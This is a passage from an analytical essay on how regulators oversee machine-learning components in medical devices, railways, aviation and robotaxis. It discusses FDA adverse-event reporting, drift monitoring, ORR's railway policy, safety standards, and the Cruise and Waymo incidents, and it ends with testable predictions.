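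The low number of reports might mean that AI-enabled devices are safer. Many only analyse images, so they can't burn or cut anyone. But we would also expect few reports if people did not recognise the devices' mistakes. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the MAUDE database. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of a different kind of device, notes that MAUDE can't provide definitive rates of adverse events, because it depends on clinicians to report them. MAUDE is more useful for learning how a device failed.

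Even that is difficult for AI-enabled devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports using an international coding system with 27 main categories of device problem. One category, A11, covers software problems in both written programs and AI systems, so the main codes, like the recall records, don't separate a model's mistakes from ordinary software faults. Only a report's written description might show the difference, and its writer may not have known which part of the device was at fault.

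*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* discusses whether a reporting system designed for all medical devices can capture the problems of AI at all. Better report codes would help analysts, but mistakes that nobody noticed would still go unreported. To find those mistakes, hospitals or manufacturers have to check a device's results routinely, even when nobody has complained.

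### Looking for drift

In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA wrote that makers test many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, methods that are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures, data and tools people were using to monitor devices in hospitals, what prompted them to look more closely, and what they did when performance declined. It was especially interested in methods already used on a large scale. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stressed that the request was neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. Its questions were basic enough to suggest that it had not yet settled on a standard method.

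The easiest approach is to monitor the device's inputs and outputs, since nobody has to know the right answers. A program can raise an alarm if scans look different from the training scans, or if the device flags more or fewer of them. But accuracy can fall seriously while outputs stay steady, as in this invented example of 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour.

| | Before drift | After drift |
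|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 49 | 40 |
| False alarms | 31 | 40 |
| Scans flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Tumours missed | 1 | 10 |

The device flags 8% of scans in both periods, so a program that tracked only this percentage would not detect the tenfold increase in misses. Experts could detect it by re-examining a random sample of the unflagged scans. If they re-examined 300 of the 920, they would expect to find about three missed tumours after the drift, compared with about one missed tumour for every three samples of that size before it.

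This is far better evidence than waiting for complaints, but the experts have to read 300 scans to find three mistakes, and they may miss some tumours themselves. A hospital could reduce the work by sampling more heavily after it buys a scanner or begins treating a new group of patients, and less at other times. It would then catch sudden changes sooner but be slower to notice gradual ones.

### What a report would need to record

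A MAUDE report names the device and its maker, gives the dates, and classifies the event as a malfunction, injury, death or other, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. It also has room for descriptions by the person reporting and the manufacturer. That can be enough for a broken part. For a learned component, an investigator would need to know more:

| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and its settings | Finding every other copy that makes the same mistake |
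| The input, such as the scan, and the component's output | Reproducing the mistake |
| What the operator saw and did | Learning whether the human check worked |
| The right answer, and how and when someone established it | Confirming that the component was wrong |
| Conditions, such as the type of scanner and any implants | Looking for a pattern |
| Number of similar uses in the same period | Calculating a rate |

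Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports of missed tumours from 12 hospitals. If the reports leave out the conditions, the mistakes look unrelated. If they show that nine involved one type of scanner, which the hospitals use for only 15% of their scans, the regulator has a lead, because it would expect about two by chance. The form should also cover mistakes that the operator caught. These are probably more common than injuries and, like the A320's brief descent, can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

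A longer form could discourage clinicians from filing the reports the database depends on. The device could fill in the version, input, output and scanner type automatically, leaving clinicians to add what only they know. It would have to store this information long enough for investigators to use it, since a missed tumour may not come to light for a year or more, and hospitals would have to protect patients' privacy during that time. The maker would also have to keep every version it had released, so that investigators could still reproduce an old version's mistakes after an update.

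## Does the record predict the oversight of learned components?

Good incident records won't stop regulators of learned components from repeating the mistakes they made with conventional software. The argument for expecting them to do so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Regulators handled software well where engineers could write down what it had to do, a safe fallback existed, and people could see when something went wrong.
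2. They handled it badly where nobody examined an assumption, a change looked small, or reviewers knew too little.
3. Learned components make requirements harder to write, fallbacks harder to find and failures harder to see. They also bring more hidden assumptions, more changes that look small, and more evidence that reviewers can't judge.
4. Unless regulators adopt new methods, the same blind spots will therefore recur.

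### What the cases can support

The A320 recall fits the first premise best, since Airbus had a safe earlier version of the software and a crew had noticed the fault. In other cases, having one or two of the favourable conditions was not enough. On the Cambrian line, engineers had identified what the display must show, and trains could stop, but nobody could see that the speed limits were gone. MCAS had a written requirement, but the requirement was wrong.

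The first two premises also describe different stages of a fault's history. Unexamined assumptions, small changes and ignorance let a fault into service. Fallbacks and visible failures then limit the harm it does until someone removes it. The A320 fault, for example, could enter service despite the regulators' checks and still not cause a crash.

A more serious objection is that most of these cases are known only because something went wrong. Suppose regulators approve 1,000 systems, ten fail badly, and investigators find an unexamined assumption behind each failure. If only 50 of the systems had such an assumption, one in five of those failed, so the assumption is a strong warning sign. If 900 had one, only one in 90 of those failed, so it is hardly a warning sign. Accident reports can't show which is true, because nobody investigates the systems that worked.

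Some comparisons partly avoid this problem. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software error, but only the Therac-20 had circuits that made the error harmless. The French and Welsh railways used the same supplier's system, but only the French version kept speed limits through a restart. Knight and Leveson chose their 27 programs before anyone knew which would fail together. These comparisons are good evidence for the value of independent safeguards. The evidence about small changes is weaker, because the FDA counted the changes that led to recalls but not the harmless ones. Overall, the cases are better evidence of how software fails than of how often it fails.

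The four sectors also differ. A train can usually stop when something fails, but an airliner in flight can't, and a missed tumour leaves no wreckage to investigate. AECL and Boeing worked in different industries under different regulators, yet each ruled out the kind of failure that later killed people. Such mistakes seem likely to recur in any sector, but which of them do the most harm will depend on the sector.

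### Monitors and unfamiliar inputs

The third premise is clearly right about requirements. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, points out that the training examples that specify a learned component's behaviour are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser reading. Developers have to assume that the component will behave sensibly between the examples. If it recognises a person at 20 and 40 metres, it should also do so at 30, but nothing guarantees this.

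Engineers can reply that a learned component doesn't have to be reliable if other equipment limits the harm it can do. The committee agrees that such equipment is necessary. It compares the best image classifier's 97% accuracy on a standard test with the error rate of one in a billion often expected of safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is per picture and the second is usually per hour. But if every mistake were dangerous, safeguards would have to catch all but about one in 30 million of them to reach one in a billion.

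A simple monitor can do this for a component that controls a train's speed. A recognition component is harder to monitor, because the monitor has to detect when the component is outside the conditions it was trained for. Satellite positioning can show whether a car is on a permitted road, but detecting fog may take another learned component, and the National Academies point out that this second component will make mistakes too.

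Detecting unfamiliar objects is also unreliable, because a network learns to represent only the features that help with its training task. If everyone in the training pictures is standing, representing posture does not help with the task. A monitor that examines the network's internal representation of someone lying on the track may therefore detect nothing unusual, even if the network has failed to recognise a person.

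Monitoring works better when the component can signal low confidence in its output. In one of the committee's examples, a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it slows down and moves closer until it can. The signal doesn't help when the component gives a wrong output with high confidence. Monitors are therefore a good answer to the argument for many control tasks, but only a partial one for recognition.

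### Testing on far more data

Developers can also test learned components on far more data than AECL ever collected for the Therac-25. How much this helps depends on how the hazards are distributed. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, warn that driverless cars may face a "heavy-tailed" distribution, with very many hazards that are each very rare. They argue that developers may then be unable to find enough of these hazards before release.

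The invented example below shows why. In both columns, a car meets a dangerous situation equally often.

| | Ten common hazards | 1,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| How often a car meets each one | Once in a million miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| How often it meets any of them | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 100,000 miles |
| Kinds met in 10 million miles | Almost certainly all ten | About 95 |
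| Kinds met in 270 million miles | All ten | About 930 |

If the developer corrects every hazard it encounters, ten million miles of testing remove nearly all the risk from common hazards but less than a tenth of the risk from rare ones. A fleet that drives 270 million miles encounters most of the rare hazards too, so the objection about data has merit. But nearly all of those miles come after approval, when the public is exposed to the hazards that remain. The calculation also depends on every correction working and no new hazards appearing.

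The premise is weakest on visibility. Driverless cars record what their sensors detect, and bystanders can see when one blocks a fire engine. Investigators often have better evidence about such a car than AECL had about the Therac-25. The visibility of a failure depends more on the task than on whether the component is learned.

### ORR's case for existing rules

In January 2026, three British ministers asked the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the railway regulator, to plan how it would enable safe AI-powered innovation. ORR replied in its May 2026 action plan that its role is "not to regulate AI itself" and that it will apply existing safety law to AI instead of writing technology-specific rules. It also agrees with GBRX, a technology body for Britain's railway, that regulators don't need wholly new models of assurance.

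The case for this position is strong. British law already requires railway companies to control risks, whatever technology creates them. A separate rule for AI would need a definition of AI, and suppliers would argue about whether their products fell under it. Accidents can also involve both AI and other parts of the railway. The Cambrian failure involved a database, a display, a human check and poor communication between engineers, and a learned component would operate alongside similar things. A company that manages all these risks together is more likely to notice how they interact.

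ORR's framework is also flexible. Under the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment, a company that plans a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in safe use, or estimating the risk explicitly. In deciding whether a change is significant, the company has to consider how novel and complex it is, as well as recent changes that it judged not significant. The requirement to consider earlier changes addresses their gradual accumulation, which JATR found the FAA's rules did not adequately cover.

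New rules might also solve the wrong problem, since few people in the industry know about the existing standards and guidance. They could delay equipment that is safer than what it replaces. In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), Stephanie Tobyn, director of strategy, policy and regulation at the Office of Rail and Road, said the plan provides "regulatory stability".

ORR may also have time to learn, because the AI projects it is following include timetabling, equipment maintenance and network operations, where many mistakes would cause delay rather than a collision. Writing detailed rules for learned obstacle detectors today would involve a lot of guesswork. ORR says it will keep the plan under review and intends to report by the end of March 2027 on whether different approaches, possibly including sandboxes (supervised trials), would help.

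### Standards that assume a specification

Koopman and Widen criticize the standards that car makers use to demonstrate safety. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software, defines a hazard as a possible source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. They conclude that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, but MCAS did what it was designed to do and was still unsafe.

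Learned components add a further problem because they lack a specification. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) diagram conventional development as a series of specifications and put question marks where a learned component's specifications should be.

ISO 26262 also grades a hazard partly by whether the driver could control the vehicle if something went wrong. A robotaxi has no driver, so this criterion can't be applied to it.

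A later standard, ISO 21448, addresses some of these problems, including incomplete requirements and the limits of sensors. Its users repeatedly search for dangerous situations they had not identified. But it is still based on the assumption that developers can make the specification complete enough before release. Koopman and Widen prefer UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires makers to choose safety metrics to track in service and to improve the system as they learn.

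Other safety engineers agree there is a problem. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 seminar, describes it as widely accepted that AI disrupts the methods of safety engineering. Koopman helped organise the seminar, so its support is not fully independent, but the National Academies committee also found that new standards, regulations and testing methods are needed.

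ORR and the critics disagree less than they seem to, because ORR is mainly defending legal duties while the critics are attacking methods of meeting them. Suppose a company wants to use a learned obstacle detector on a main-line train and tries each of the three ways of accepting a risk:

- It can't rely on a long-established code of practice, because the established codes cover software whose requirements someone could write.
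- It can't easily compare the detector with a similar one, because no learned detector has a long record on the main line. It could use human drivers for comparison, but the detector may miss people whom drivers would see.
- It can estimate the risk from tests, but the estimate holds only for the tested conditions.

The framework therefore doesn't require a complete specification. ORR is right that the law can accommodate the detector, but it doesn't specify how many pictures to test it on, how to choose them, or how much to trust the result when the weather changes. If ORR's updated guidance, due by the end of 2026, only repeats that companies must manage digital risks like any others, the companies and their assessors will have to answer these questions themselves.

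EASA, by contrast, is writing additional specifications for AI. ORR's approach is reasonable for timetables, but EASA's seems better for components that could kill someone, provided the specifications are easy to revise.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

Road vehicles are the closest thing to a large trial of learned components in dangerous work, but they are regulated differently from trains and aircraft. The US federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve car designs before sale. Makers certify that their cars meet federal standards, which mostly cover conventional features, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. California also requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and operate driverless cars.

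In July 2023, Philip Koopman told Congress that existing regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies developing driverless cars (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath.

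The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. It later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports.

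Cruise's robotaxi did its worst harm while pulling over to reach a safe state. Pulling over is usually sensible, but here it required knowing where the pedestrian was. Even stopping can cause harm on a road. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, in some cases by stopping in the way. These cases support the premise that learned components are often used where safe fallbacks are harder to find, though the difficulty comes as much from the open road as from the learning.

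### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 because they could hit gates and chains. In November, the California DMV greatly expanded the area of the state where Waymo could operate, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they could pass stopped school buses. Both recalls were software updates.

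In spring 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times. The company stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said the incident caused no injuries or collisions. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that these incidents led the DMV to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

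*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The vehicles could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one recall still had no remedy at the end of the month.

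The DMV did better here than the FAA after the Lion Air crash. It acted within a week, before anyone was hurt, and chose a restriction that worked even if Waymo's explanation was wrong. It could also remove one use of the product and leave the rest, so Waymo still carries passengers on city streets.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because the incursions continued "despite corrective actions and restrictions". A learned component may pass tests on the closures that prompted a correction and still fail at a closure that looks different. The public accounts don't establish whether this happened here, and conventional route-planning software could also have been at fault.

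Before it lets Waymo's cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Showing that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake, by the same arithmetic used for lamps. Three identical cars at the same closure would count as little more than one test, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

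California introduced rules specifically for driverless cars in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes one that bars the cars from an area during a public safety emergency and requires any car already inside to leave. If officials send the boundary electronically, conventional software can enforce it, so the car doesn't have to recognise yellow tape or smoke. Highway authorities could also send the boundaries of planned construction closures, though someone would have to keep the information correct.

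### Eighty-two per cent fewer injury crashes

Waymo has compared its crashes over 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same cities. It found 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, or 841 fewer. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. Waymo also found 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

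An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

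The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That could lower the injury figures without safer driving, but it doesn't explain why there were fewer crashes of all kinds.

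This is strong evidence for those who want to extend existing rules. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, even though nobody wrote a complete specification of a pedestrian. Federal recall law, written for mechanical cars, has also worked for software updates to a whole fleet. In his 2023 testimony, Koopman expected the industry to need at least five more years to make the technology safe and reliable at scale. The crash figures suggest he was too pessimistic about city streets, although the freeway bar shows that the work is unfinished.

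The critics can reply that an average may hide the hazard that worries a regulator. The IIHS study included no freeway driving, and an earlier edition of Waymo's figures used human crash rates on surface streets for comparison. Entering a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash. If 15 such incursions had each injured a road worker, Waymo's total would have risen from about 185 injury crashes to 200. A regulator would not ignore those injuries, even though Waymo's advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to just over 80%.

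Koopman and Widen therefore want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers overall, and also to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, driving negligently or breaking the rules of the road. NHTSA already works partly this way, because it looks for patterns of dangerous behaviour and has not historically weighed them against a vehicle's overall record.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, drew the opposite lesson from the IIHS study. He said data from millions of miles should count for more than one viral video. This is good advice for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the road at all, but it is less useful for deciding whether they can handle construction zones, where a few incidents may be most of the available evidence.

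Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles. Even 270 million miles are too few to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below one. That would take 300 million miles without a death, and any software update during those miles would weaken the result. The IIHS researchers also had to read crash reports to classify them, and their paper, *Rise of the machines*, warns that this method is unsustainable as fleets grow.

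Railway regulators should be careful about applying either side's conclusion to trains. American cars reach the road with less prior assessment than ORR requires, so the recurring incursions don't show that ORR's framework would fail. Being safer than human motorists is also a low standard for a train, because rail passengers are already much safer than people in cars.

### Predictions that could fail

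Learned components can perform very well without a complete specification, and regulators can respond quickly when mistakes are visible, so the argument holds only in a narrower form. Regulators are most likely to miss the same kinds of problems again where a component's task is recognition, where no simpler device can check it, and where its mistakes look ordinary. Some regulators are already adopting new methods, including EASA's learning assurance and the FDA's predetermined change control plans, so this prediction applies mainly to conditions those methods don't cover.

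| Sector | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | By the end of 2028, a robotaxi company will issue another recall for behaviour that an earlier recall was meant to correct. | Fleets keep growing, and no corrected behaviour returns. |
| Medicine | Planned rechecks and research studies will reveal most serious declines in the accuracy of AI-enabled devices. | Adverse-event reports are the first sign in most known cases. |
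| Medicine | The first serious harm from a change under a PCCP will involve patients or equipment that the planned tests left out. | The tests covered them, and the harm had another cause. |
| Aviation | Until at least 2030, the FAA and EASA will not let a learned component do a job where its mistakes could be catastrophic unless a conventional safeguard protects the aircraft. | Either agency approves one based on learning assurance alone. |
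| Railways | ORR will publish specific advice on testing learned components before a learned obstacle detector replaces a driver's lookout on the main line. | A detector enters service under general guidance alone. |
| Nuclear power | Separately trained networks proposed as backups for each other will fail together much more often than independence predicts. | On difficult inputs, they fail together about as often as independence predicts. |
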